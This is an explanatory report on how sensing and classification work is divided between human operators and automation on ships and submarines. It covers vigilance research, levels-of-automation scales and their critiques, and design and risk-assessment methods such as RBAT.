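# Levels of automation and the division of work between operators and machines in maritime and military sensing

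## What work is divided when a ship or a warship watches its surroundings?

Ships, submarines and air-defence units watch the sea and air around them with radar, sonar, cameras and radio receivers. A person or a machine has to notice each object these sensors pick up, follow its movement, work out what it is and judge whether it matters. People once did nearly all of this by eye, ear and pencil. Machines now do part of it, and their share varies by ship and by function. Researchers use the term "task allocation" for the assignment of each function to a person, a machine or both. They use "level of automation" for how much of a function the machine does, from none of it to all of it without informing anyone.

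In this report, a contact is an object that a sensor has detected, whether or not anyone knows what it is. A track is a record of a contact's position, course and speed, updated over time. Classification means assigning a contact to a category, such as fishing vessel, submarine, mine or hostile aircraft.

### The sensors

Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the direction and delay of the echoes to find a contact's bearing (its direction from one's own ship) and range. Passive sonar listens for noise in the water and gives a bearing but no direct measure of range. Active sonar measures range by sending out a pulse of sound and timing the echo, but the pulse reveals the sender. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio, so it cannot detect a vessel that carries no transmitter or has switched it off. Cameras provide images,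 and modern submarines carry theirs on an optronic mast. Fay, Stanton and Roberts explain in *All at Sea with User Interfaces* that this mast sends images down a fibre-optic link, so the control room no longer has to sit directly beneath a periscope tube. Warships also have receivers for other vessels' radar and radio transmissions.

The unaided eye still belongs on this list. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of research on sustained attention for Sandia National Laboratories, names smoke, flares, swimmers, torpedo wakes, debris, life rafts and low-flying aircraft as things that radar detects poorly or not at all. Radar can also show objects that are not there, and a look-out can check whether they are real.

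### A trawler seen from a merchant bridge

A merchant ship with a plain radar and no automatic plotting encounters a trawler at night. An officer of the watch runs the bridge, and a second crew member keeps the look-out that international rules require. Detection occurs when the look-out reports a light on the starboard bow or the officer notices an echo on the radar screen.

The officer then tracks the echo by hand, measuring its range and bearing every few minutes and marking them on a plotting sheet. Suppose the echo is 6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 040 degrees, and six minutes later it is 5 miles away on the same bearing. The range is closing at 10 knots and the bearing is steady, so the two vessels will meet in half an hour if neither changes course or speed. The officer sees a green light above a white one through binoculars, which marks a vessel trawling. This classification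 matters because a merchant ship under power normally has to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing. The officer judges the risk of collision, alters course and keeps plotting to see whether the bearing begins to change.

One person has done almost every step in the chain for this contact. While the officer is working on the plot, either the look-out notices the next contact or it goes unnoticed until the officer is free.

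### The same trawler heard from a submarine

A submarine below periscope depth cannot see out, and it avoids active sonar to stay hidden. In *Go Deeper, Go Deeper*, Roberts, Stanton and Fay explain that it relies on passive sonar, which gives only the bearing of a noise as definite information. A team then turns the bearings into a picture of the surroundings. Their control-room simulator, modelled on a serving submarine, has nine stations: two for sonar operators and one for their controller, two for target motion analysis (working out range, course and speed from bearings), and one each for the periscope, ship control, the operations officer and the officer of the watch.

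Fay and colleagues describe how a sonar operator detects the trawler, either by hearing it against the background of the ocean or by spotting it on a "waterfall" display. Each new line of data appears at the top of this display and pushes the older lines down, so a steady noise from one direction draws a trace down the screen. Quiet or intermittent noises may leave no clear trace, and the systems they describe did not highlight them. Even in a control room with little automation, the computer follows a contact's bearing automatically once the operator has given the contact an identifier.

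For classification the operator turns to a display that splits the noise into its separate frequencies and compares them with a database of known vessels. A further display shows how fast the propeller shaft turns. Speed follows from a division:

speed in knots = shaft revolutions per minute ÷ turns per knot

Turns per knot depends on the type of vessel. The operator takes it from the database or estimates it, so the speed estimate can be no more accurate than the classification. A shaft turning at 120 revolutions per minute means 10 knots for a vessel that needs 12 turns per knot and 15 knots for one that needs 8.

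The analysts receive each bearing as a "cut", a straight line on a chart running out from the submarine's position at that moment. They lay a movable strip with one mark per cut over these lines and shift it until every mark falls on its line. The strip then represents one path the trawler could have taken, but other paths fit as well. If the submarine is hardly moving, a slow vessel close by and a fast one farther off produce the same bearings, so an analyst who assumes 15 knots when the true speed is 10 will place the contact 50% farther away than it is. When the analysts are satisfied, they share the solution with the rest of the control room, and the computer moves the contact's marker at the assumed course and speed until somebody corrects it.

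A wrong classification early in the chain can therefore give the officer of the watch a wrong distance. Fay and colleagues cite the *Karen*, a fishing vessel that the sonar team of a Royal Navy submarine classified as a merchant ship. The team judged it farther away than it was, and the submarine ran into its nets. British accident investigators found that the equipment was working but the command team was overloaded and had too little time to reassess its contacts. The software did not check classifications, although Fay and colleagues think it could have.

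The officer of the watch judges the danger and chooses a response, working mostly from what others report. Roberts and Stanton, in *Macrocognition in Submarine Command and Control*, recorded who spoke to whom in ten teams of eight people across three kinds of operation. Junior operators assessed the contacts, while the sonar controller and the operations officer handled more messages than anyone except the officer of the watch. Nine of the teams were novices with a day's training, and an experimenter played their officer of the watch, so the study is better evidence about how the work is structured than about how well submariners do it. Information can be held up in the control room because every contact passes through two or three people who are already talking.

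### Situation awareness and workload

This work supports situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. A merchant officer perceives a light and an echo, understands that they belong to a trawler with its gear out, and projects that the two vessels will meet in half an hour. Perception can occur without the other two, as in the *Karen* case, where the submarine team heard the vessel clearly. Fay and colleagues object that Endsley's definition fits one mind better than a control room, where the knowledge is spread over many people and displays and no one person holds all of it. Both descriptions are useful, but the decision to turn usually rests with one officer, whose own understanding has to be good enough to make it.

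Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and time. It rises with the number of contacts, and people respond by changing how they work. Roberts and colleagues gave submarine teams one scenario with five contacts and another with ten. In both, the teams had to track a warship covertly among fishing boats and other traffic. With five contacts, they could alternate more often between looking through the periscope and going deep. With ten, they did so less and had to rely on sonar, which is more ambiguous. The ten-contact scenario also began after a near collision had forced the submarine deep, so the scenarios differed in more than the number of contacts.

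One reason to hand some of the work to machines is that new sensors add data while navies try to reduce crews. Another is that almost nothing happens on some watches. According to See, sentries may stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Their observers were trained and motivated, yet the longer they watched, the more submarine blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), date this request to 1943 and define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli.

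Mackworth reduced the radar watch to a blank white dial with a single black pointer. The pointer moved 0.3 inches around the circumference once a second, but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches instead. People had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump, which was visible to anyone paying attention. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (2022), reports that the pointer was 6 inches long and made 12 double jumps in 20 minutes. At that rate, a two-hour session had about 7,200 movements, of which 72, or one in a hundred, were double jumps.

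A hit is a signal that the observer reports, a miss is one the observer fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of a signal that is not there. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, hits among Mackworth's observers fell by about 10 percent within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement, and many laboratories have reproduced it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such work, reprints curves from three of them, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from roughly 85 to 75 percent; in the other two, they started near 70 percent and ended just above 50 percent.

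Mackworth also tried remedies. According to Shalev, a half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. Waiting for a telephone call during the test made people perform worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft and were warned to expect more signals once it entered a danger zone, but this made no difference to their performance.

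### What declines, and whether it declines at sea

A falling hit rate can have several causes, and signal detection theory gives a way to separate two of them. It treats each report as a decision under doubt. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the observer can tell signals from everything else:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The criterion is how sure the observer wants to be before reporting. An observer with a d′ of 1.9 who accepts 5 percent false alarms will detect about 60 percent of signals. If the same observer becomes more cautious and false alarms fall to 1 percent, hits fall to about a third, even though the observer can see just as well as before.

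*Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that growing caution often explains the decrement, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are, and that sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks with faint signals or a rapid stream of events. The later review reaches a less certain conclusion. It traces the disagreement back to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found a shift in criterion and J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. It also adds a third possibility, that observers may stop attending for a while by looking away or daydreaming. Such lapses are hard to distinguish in the data from a combination of the other two causes. The cause matters when designing a watch, because a brighter blip should help an observer whose sensitivity is failing but does little for one who is looking away.

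Results from realistic watches are more mixed than those from the clock. In an eight-day study by Van Leeuwen and colleagues, described by See, 30 bridge officers stood watches of four hours on and eight off in a simulator, amid recorded North Sea and Channel traffic. On a separate attention test, they reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of every watch than at the start. This shows that the officers had tired, but not how many ships they would have missed. *A Simulation Study of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation, Time of Watch*, by D'Amico, Kaufman and Saxe, measured how quickly mates in a ship simulator detected traffic. Lack of sleep appeared to harm their watchkeeping, but the conclusion rested on many weak indicators and no strong one.

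In another study that See reports, Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft tracks into the live picture that North American air-defence operators were monitoring. Detection declined with time on watch only on the midnight shift, so See seems generous in counting the result as agreement with laboratory findings.

Sonar listening is a clearer exception. In *Aural Detection Performance Over a 129 Minute Simulated Sonar Watch*, operators listened for six contacts in each 43-minute period, and their detection did not change significantly from one period to the next. The report attributes this to the regular supply of contacts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mackworth's observers had about four times as many signals per hour and their performance still declined. Part of the difference may be that the sonar operators were listening, since See finds that performance generally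 declines less when people listen than when they look. The half-hour decline is therefore a valid concern for monotonous visual monitoring, but it is a poor predictor of performance on any particular bridge or in any particular control room.

When a machine takes over detection, the operator still has a long watch to keep, now monitoring the machine in case it fails or meets something unusual. *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out that the same problems of vigilance then return. The merchant officer who plotted the trawler by hand also knew its bearing, its range and how both had changed, because the job was to work them out. An officer who receives a finished track may know none of this. Human-factors researchers describe operators as out of the loop when they have lost track of a process because a machine has been running it. How far automation produces this state is a matter for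 experiment, but it is a clear risk on the bridge. If the plotting stops while the trawler is 5 miles off and closing at 10 knots, the officer has less than half an hour to work out its movements and act.

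## How are levels of automation described, and what do the scales leave out?

An officer can plot a trawler by hand or receive a finished track from a computer, and there are many arrangements in between. The computer might list the possible classes, propose one, or label the track without alerting the officer. Engineers and researchers grade these arrangements on numbered scales, most of which go back to a 1978 list about undersea vehicles.

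### Ten levels for an undersea vehicle

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could use such machines to search for, recover and handle objects under water. Steering every movement by hand is awkward from a distance. If commands and replies travel as sound, at about 1,500 metres a second, an operator whose vehicle is 1,500 metres away waits two seconds to learn the result of each command. A computer on the vehicle can do parts of the work alone while the person supervises, and Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation describe how much the computer does.

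The table uses the shorter version of the levels in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, as does most later work. The right-hand column applies each level to classifying a sonar contact in a submarine control room.

| Level | What the machine does | Example: classifying a sonar contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out the class alone |
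| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every class in its database |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the three classes that fit best |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Proposes "fishing vessel" |
| 5 | Acts on the suggestion if the person approves | Labels the track when the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Labels the track after 30 seconds unless the operator presses "reject" |
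| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Labels the track and displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Labels the track and records the change on a history page |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Displays a message only for changes that its program ranks as important |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Labels the track exactly as if an operator had done it |

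From level 2 to level 4 the machine offers the operator fewer options, but nothing happens until the operator acts. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion once the operator approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator objects within a set time. Suppose the machine mistakes a fishing vessel for a merchant ship, as the sonar team did with the *Karen*, while the operator is busy with another contact. At level 5 the track stays unlabelled, but at level 6 the machine labels it a merchant ship after 30 seconds, and the analysts start working out its distance by assuming a merchant ship's speed.

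A veto also gives the operator less control when several contacts arrive together. If ten appear at once and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each proposed class, a 30-second window leaves time to check only one. The other nine labels go onto the tracks unchecked, so for those contacts the machine is effectively at level 7. The scale includes neither the length of the window nor the number of windows open at once.

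From level 7 up, the machine always acts, and the levels differ in what the operator learns afterwards. The step from 7 to 8 is larger than it looks, because at level 8 the machine reports only when asked, and the operator has to suspect an error before asking about it.

The numbers therefore measure different things in different parts of the list: first how many options the machine offers, then who has the authority to act, then what the machine tells the person. They put the levels in order, but there is no reason to think the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

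### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels fit some jobs badly. A sonar filter removes background noise continuously, and no operator could approve or veto each removal. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work into four stages, each with its own level from fully manual to fully automatic:

- **Information acquisition** covers sensing, filtering and drawing attention to something new. The look-out does this on reporting a light.
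- **Information analysis** covers working out what the information means, including a contact's class, speed and future position.
- **Decision and action selection** covers choosing what to do, such as turning to starboard.
- **Action implementation** covers doing it, such as putting the rudder over.

A system can be automatic at one stage and manual at the others. A ship's autopilot holds whatever course the officer sets, so it is highly automatic at the implementation stage, but it does not detect a trawler or decide to avoid it.

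One computer aid for passive sonar might filter noise and propose a class for each contact, while a second might also recommend a manoeuvre. The model does not fix the number of levels, so this example uses three: "none", "medium", where the machine proposes and a person decides, and "high", where the machine acts without a person's approval.

| Stage | Aid that proposes a class | Aid that also recommends a manoeuvre |
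|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: filters noise and highlights new traces | High: the same |
| Information analysis | Medium: proposes a class for the operator to accept or reject | Medium: the same |
| Decision and action selection | None: the officer of the watch decides alone | Medium: recommends a course and speed, which the officer may ignore |
| Action implementation | None: the crew steers | None: the crew steers |

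Researchers combine stage and level into the degree of automation. A higher level at the same stage counts as more automation, and so does the same level at a later stage. The aid that recommends a manoeuvre has the higher degree of automation because its level matches the simpler aid's at three stages and exceeds it at one.

Not every pair of systems can be put in order like this. Imagine a self-labelling aid, which filters noise and puts a class on the track without asking, but gives no advice on manoeuvres. It does more than the manoeuvre aid in analysis and less in choosing an action. Adding up scores does not settle which has the higher degree. With none as 0, medium as 2 and high as 3, the totals are:

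manoeuvre aid: 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 7

self-labelling aid: 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6

If medium scores 1 instead, the manoeuvre aid drops to 5 and the self-labelling aid stays at 6. Both ways of scoring keep the levels in the right order, and the model gives no reason to prefer either. Degree of automation is an ordinal measure, so it can be used to rank systems but not to measure how far apart they are. It cannot be used even to rank pairs like this one, because the result depends on which scoring is chosen.

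The profile also does not show that each of its four stages feeds the next, so a wrong class can lead to a wrong manoeuvre. Errors by the filter can do harm even though it works at the earliest stage, because an operator who hears only the filtered sound cannot notice a faint trace that has been removed, whereas a wrong class can still be rejected. It therefore matters a great deal whether the operator can still listen to the raw sound, and the table's rating of "high" for the filter does not show this.

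The ten levels and the four stages also describe a machine working with one person, but a submarine control room has several people. The sonar operator who accepts a class proposed by the machine is working at level 5, but the officer of the watch sees only a label on a track and has had no chance to approve or veto it.

### Scales for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, had a different purpose when it drew up its scale. It wanted to find out how its existing conventions would apply to a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), a ship that can to a varying degree operate independently of human interaction. Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a note for members of the shipowners' insurer West P&I, lists the four degrees of autonomy that the IMO used in this scoping exercise:

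- **Degree 1:** Seafarers on board operate the ship with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, with seafarers ready to take control.
- **Degree 2:** People elsewhere control the ship, and there are seafarers on board.
- **Degree 3:** People elsewhere control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- **Degree 4:** The ship is fully autonomous and can make decisions and act independently.

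The step from degree 1 to degree 2 moves the person in control off the ship, and the step to degree 3 removes the crew. Only the step to degree 4 necessarily gives a machine more authority.

A ship at a higher degree can be less automated than one at a lower degree. If a ship with no crew meets the trawler, a person ashore may watch its cameras, recognise the trawler's lights and steer around it. That ship is at degree 3, although a person did the classifying, the deciding and the steering. A fully crewed ship fits degree 1 even when its computer does the work at all four stages, detecting the trawler, classifying it and altering course while an officer stands ready to take over.

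Degree 1 also causes confusion for ordinary ships. Crossley reports that some declarations now ask for a vessel's degree of autonomy, and that the wording of degree 1 seems to fit any modern ship with alarms and an integrated bridge. Owners of conventionally operated ships are advised to answer "Not applicable". The IMO did not intend the degrees to classify ships in service, and its MASS Code instead addresses each function separately.

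Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and check ships against them, have their own scales. Lloyd's Register introduced one in 2016 with six levels, AL1 to AL6. Marine Link's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016) described the highest as a fully autonomous ship that needed no access during a mission. Lloyd's Register later renamed the "autonomy levels" "accessibility levels" and applied them to each system on the ship. Maritime London, which promotes the city's maritime services, describes a range from AL0, for no access, to AL5, for autonomous monitoring and control that nobody on board needs to approve or can override.

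AL2 means electronic access for "remote or autonomous monitoring". A radar picture therefore gets the same level whether a person ashore or only a program is watching it. This difference matters a great deal when asking who will notice a trawler, though it may matter little to an engineer securing the data link.

The Norwegian classification society DNV separates the questions more carefully, treating the location of control, the degree of human involvement and the independence of the system as three dimensions in *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*. Its rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships, in effect since 1 January 2025, cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. DNV distinguishes four modes of operation (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy) and lists separately whether control is on board, off the ship or both.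 The separation is still incomplete, because "remote control" partly describes where control is.

A proposal for warships leaves location out. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) adapted a scale for cars from SAE International, an engineering body. At levels 0 to 2 the operator is in control, and the automation supplies alerts and information, handles minor parts of the task, or handles significant parts of it. At level 3 the automation is in control and the operator monitors it. At level 4 the automation can run by itself in selected environments, and at level 5 in all of them. Moving from level 4 to level 5 widens the conditions in which the machine can work but does not necessarily give it more authority over any one contact.

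Frizell and Weir consider levels 3 and 4 dangerous on a warship because an operator might have to take over at short notice after battle damage, with little recent practice, in a situation too complicated for the automation. They also see a trade-off at level 4, where a system that can run alone only occasionally saves little work, but one that runs alone most of the time causes the operator to lose the skill needed to replace it.

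They also argue that giving a whole vessel one level is useful only if the vessel is entirely autonomous. A six-point scale from a European Defence Agency group does grade the whole ship, which they think may suit smaller vessels better. Even for a single system, the level depends on how the task is defined. The sonar aid might count as level 5 if its task is to filter noise, but the same software is at level 1 or 2 if the task is to find out what is around the submarine.

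Frizell and Weir warn that drawing the boundary too narrowly can hide the need for an operator. In their example, a team leader has several operators, each working with automation at level 2 or below. The designers then automate two of the jobs and leave one person to monitor both. This creates a level 3 relationship, which designers could miss if they looked at each automated job separately.

### The case against levels

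The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and found them of little help to designers. A mission involves many functions, some of them running at the same time, and the person and the computer may share each one differently. A vehicle can therefore be at several levels at once, and the levels can change between phases of the mission.

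The board also thought that military planners had misread Sheridan's work. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but the planners treated each level as a milestone in developing a more autonomous vehicle. In the board's account, this directed attention to what the computer could do and away from what the person and computer could achieve together. The resulting designs coped badly with unexpected events, and extra staff had to compensate.

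In its evidence on drones, the board found that as many as 170 people might support one combat air patrol. More data from the Predator drone had increased the number of analysts needed by 30%, while only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. These figures are a good reason to count the people who process what a sensor collects, but they do not show that numbered levels caused the problem, because the board did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not.

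Its alternative was to examine every design from three points of view. Designers would ask which people the automation serves (from the sensor operator to the mission commander), how the division of work changes during the mission, and what the design gives up for its benefits. For example, an algorithm that gives the best results in familiar situations may be brittle in new ones. A sonar classifier tuned to the vessels in its database might do badly on a vessel missing from it, and the classifier's level of automation would not show this weakness.

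The board's objection applies most strongly to scales that give a whole vehicle a single number, including the IMO's degrees. It applies less to the four-stage model, which allows different levels for different kinds of work. The alternative also requires designers to allocate each function to the person, the computer or both. If they choose "both", they still need to specify how much the computer does.

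Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, raises an objection that does apply to the four stages. Shneiderman argues that a single line from human control to full automation makes designers think that more automation must mean less human control, and proposes plotting the two on separate axes instead. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and low automation. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. Shneiderman also quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

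A sonar aid could be high on both axes too. It might filter noise automatically while letting the operator adjust the filter, return to the raw sound and see which frequencies led to the proposed class. The ten levels don't describe these controls, even though the controls could determine whether an operator finds a faint contact. A second axis doesn't remove the trade-off for a single action, however, because the machine either can or cannot label the track without the operator's approval. Shneiderman's axes also have no units, so two designers could reasonably put the same aid in different places on the chart.

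Researchers have also argued about these frameworks. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special journal issue that opened with a critique of the assumptions behind types and levels of automation, written by David Kaber of North Carolina State University.

The best reason to keep the scales is that they help people compare designs. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, although the choice also depends on reliability, the consequences of errors and the effect on the operator. Experimenters can use the scales more simply, to identify what differs between two versions of a system. Suppose one group of sonar operators uses the aid that proposes a class and another uses the self-labelling aid. The two aids match at every stage except analysis, so if one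 group leaves more wrong labels on the tracks, the likely cause is whether the aid needed the operator's approval to apply a label. If the second group used the manoeuvre aid with automatic labelling added, two stages would differ, and the experiment could not separate their effects.

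## How does a designer decide which parts of a monitoring task to automate?

A scale can record how much of the work of classifying contacts a sonar aid does, but a designer still has to choose the level. Methods for making that choice go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, and the newest one described here reached its current form in 2025. The early methods are based on what people and machines each do well, and later ones on how the two will work together and what happens when one of them fails.

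### Fitts's list

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the 1951 report *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which compares the abilities of people and machines in a list. Fitts and his colleagues thought people were better at detecting small amounts of light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer who uses the list assigns each task to either a person or a machine.

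In *Submarine Combat Systems Engineering Project Capstone Project*, US naval engineers Becker, Cookinham and colleagues (2011) scored each task in a submarine's combat system from 1, where people do better, to 4, where a machine should do better. They mostly assigned tasks early in the chain, which involve a lot of raw data, to machines, and later tasks, which require weighing the consequences of a decision, to people.

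These scores do not follow directly from the list. Fitts had assigned detecting faint sounds and patterns to people, but Becker and colleagues argued that a computer is good at finding patterns by comparing one sonar beam with the next. They knew the list was dated and scored the tasks with newer technology in mind. The scores therefore depend on what the scorers believe machines can do at the time, and need revising whenever the software improves. Becker and colleagues also decided to keep people in charge whatever the scores, because a mistake about a contact could have grave political consequences, which Fitts's list does not consider.

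The team then simulated a more automated control room and concluded that 23 people could do the work of 48, with operators busy about a third of the time. The team assumed that commanders decide correctly when they have the correct picture. The simulation could not show whether a smaller staff, with machines doing the early work, would understand that picture less well.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this kind of gap their main objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argued that automation changes the work, whereas such lists assume a task stays the same when a machine takes it over. An officer with an automatic radar plot no longer measures ranges and bearings, but now has to set the alarm limits, notice when the computer has swapped two tracks that crossed, and judge when to disbelieve it.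 These jobs did not exist before the computer, so nobody scored them. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines could work together, which is a better question but gives designers no way to choose a level of automation.

Under the 2003 design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, designers should also base automation on the goals of the whole system rather than on a comparison with the manual system. They may automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing the user's involvement or situation awareness. Taken literally, that would rule out many useful aids, such as an automatic plot, which reduces the officer's involvement by design.

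### Choosing a level and then testing it

Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted in 2000 that automation changes what people do, and they based a design procedure on the consequences. The designer first chooses a provisional level of automation for each of the four stages, then predicts its effect on four aspects of human performance: workload, situation awareness, skill and complacency, which here means checking a machine too little because it is usually right. If the predicted effects are bad, the designer changes the level. The designer then evaluates the resulting design against a second set of criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be, and repeats the process as needed. The procedure ends with a level, or a range of acceptable levels, for each stage.

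The sonar aid that labels tracks without the operator's approval reduces workload, but the officer may not know why a track has its label, and sonar operators who rarely classify anything get out of practice. The designer might therefore lower the analysis stage from "high" to "medium", so that the operator has to approve each label. If tests then show that the aid correctly labels 98 of 100 merchant ships but only 70 of 100 fishing vessels, the designer also has to consider the effects of each error. A wrong label on a distant merchant ship may do little harm, while a wrong label on a nearby fishing vessel could lead the submarine into its nets. The designer could let the aid label distant merchant ships alone and require approval for everything else. Formulas can help to weigh such errors, but the procedure does not set the numbers or determine how much situation awareness is worth losing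 for a given reduction in workload.

The procedure also depends on accurate predictions, and even the prediction about workload can be wrong. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021) asked 20 US military officers to fight simulated forest fires in a computer game. Each officer worked with an experimenter who played an automated agent and followed a script at a low, medium or high level of automation. The officers handed over more tasks when the agent could accept several in one message, but the workload they reported stayed about the same. The experimenters also intended the tasks to get harder as the agent improved, so the automation may have offset some extra difficulty. Even so, a designer should measure workload before counting on a reduction.

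David Kaber critiqued types and levels of automation in the special journal issue. In a reply to him, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

### Who supports whom, and who answers for the result

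A level of automation does not specify what help the person and the machine need from each other. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues addressed this in *Coactive Design* (2014) with a method called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks a job into steps and lists the abilities each step requires. For every step, the designer then considers each team member as the performer and the others as supporters.

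The designer records the answers with a colour code. For a performer, the colours show whether it can do the whole step, can do it but not with full reliability, can contribute only with help, or cannot do it at all. For a supporter, they show whether its help could improve efficiency, could improve reliability, is essential, or is impossible. Suppose camera software can recognise a trawler's lights but sometimes mistakes shore lights for them. An officer with binoculars could support the software by making the recognition more reliable. If the officer were the performer, the software could help by pointing the camera at the right bearing.

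The designer turns each useful combination into requirements for the equipment. The officer needs to see which light the software has examined, roughly predict what it will do next, and be able to make it check again. Johnson and colleagues call these observability, predictability and directability. These requirements are more useful for designing a screen than "level 4" is, but the analysis grows quickly as people and machines are added. A bridge with an officer, a look-out and one computer has three possible performers for every step, each with two possible supporters.

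*Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014), by Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, includes a simpler test among its requirements. The designer writes down who has the authority to carry out each function and who has the responsibility to answer for its outcome, then looks for mismatches. If a computer may delete a radar echo as sea clutter but the officer answers for a collision, the officer has reason to check what the computer deletes. This adds work, even if no task list includes it. At 15 seconds per check, 40 deletions an hour would take ten minutes to check.

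A computer cannot be held legally responsible, so some mismatch remains whenever it acts alone. The test is still useful because it shows where the officer must monitor the computer. The designer can then give the officer the time and information to do so, or return the decision to the officer.

### RBAT, a risk assessment for autonomous ships

None of these methods was made for a regulator who has to decide whether a proposed ship is safe enough. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned DNV to develop a method for this purpose, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), in a project that ran from August 2020 to December 2024. No specific rules existed for autonomous ships, and EMSA feared that national authorities would differ in how they interpreted the general rules for unusual designs and in the level of safety they accepted.

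*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) divides the assessment into 19 steps in five parts. In steps 1 to 4, the analyst describes the ship, dividing its mission into phases, such as arrival in port, then into operations and functions, and so on until a single person or computer system performs each action, such as "detect vessels and objects". The analyst also lists every other system each action needs. This produces a record of who does what, which the rules for autonomous ships also require.

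Steps 5 to 10 concern hazards. The analyst applies eight guidewords to each action, including "not provided", "too early/late" and "stops too soon", and considers six kinds of cause, from hardware faults to deliberate attack. That gives 48 combinations for a single action, so the method includes rules for merging those that lead to the same accident. For each remaining scenario the analyst records:

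- what must be present for an accident to happen, such as other ships or shallow water;
- how often it is present, with exposure counting as low below 1% of operating time, medium from 1% to 10% and high above that;
- any restriction, such as a speed limit;
- the worst credible outcome if nothing intervenes, and its severity.

Kvinnesland and colleagues use a harbour with a 5-knot limit to show why one scenario is not enough. At that speed, a collision with another ship might cause serious injuries but no deaths, while a collision with a small craft could still kill several people. The harbour has fewer small craft than ships, but a kayak may not appear on radar, and then no radar-based collision alarm sounds. The remaining risk can therefore be higher for a collision with a kayak than for one with a ship.

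In steps 11 to 15, the analyst looks for anything that would stop the failure from becoming an accident. The analyst rates a system's own ability to detect and recover from faults as "moderate" at most. Each further safeguard raises the rating by one level, from "medium" with one to "high", "very high" and, with four, "extremely high". A safeguard counts only if it would work under the expected conditions and does not depend on whatever has failed. Anyone involved must also have a realistic chance to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out.

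The independence rule matters most for look-out. One person may take part in several safeguards, but the analyst can count only as many of them as there are independent ways to detect the problem. For example, an operator may have four ways to stop the ship, but none of them helps if nobody has noticed a kayak.

The method also distinguishes active supervision, where a person watches continuously, from passive supervision, where a person is available and responds to an alarm. A passive supervisor cannot catch an error that triggers no alarm. Kvinnesland and colleagues estimate that passive supervision may lower the effectiveness rating by one level in many scenarios, and they prefer active supervision where detection is urgent.

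In steps 16 to 18, the analyst combines exposure, severity and the effectiveness of the safeguards into a low, medium or high risk rating. The analyst may argue for a different rating with evidence, and then tests what happens if the supervision changes, for instance when one operator has to watch two ships entering port together. In step 19, the analyst records further measures to reduce the risk. The analyst must reduce high risks whatever the cost, and medium risks as far as is reasonable. A medium risk may be acceptable if the same failure would be just as dangerous on a ship with a normal crew. Assumptions made during the analysis become safety requirements, because the safeguards may not work if those assumptions are wrong.

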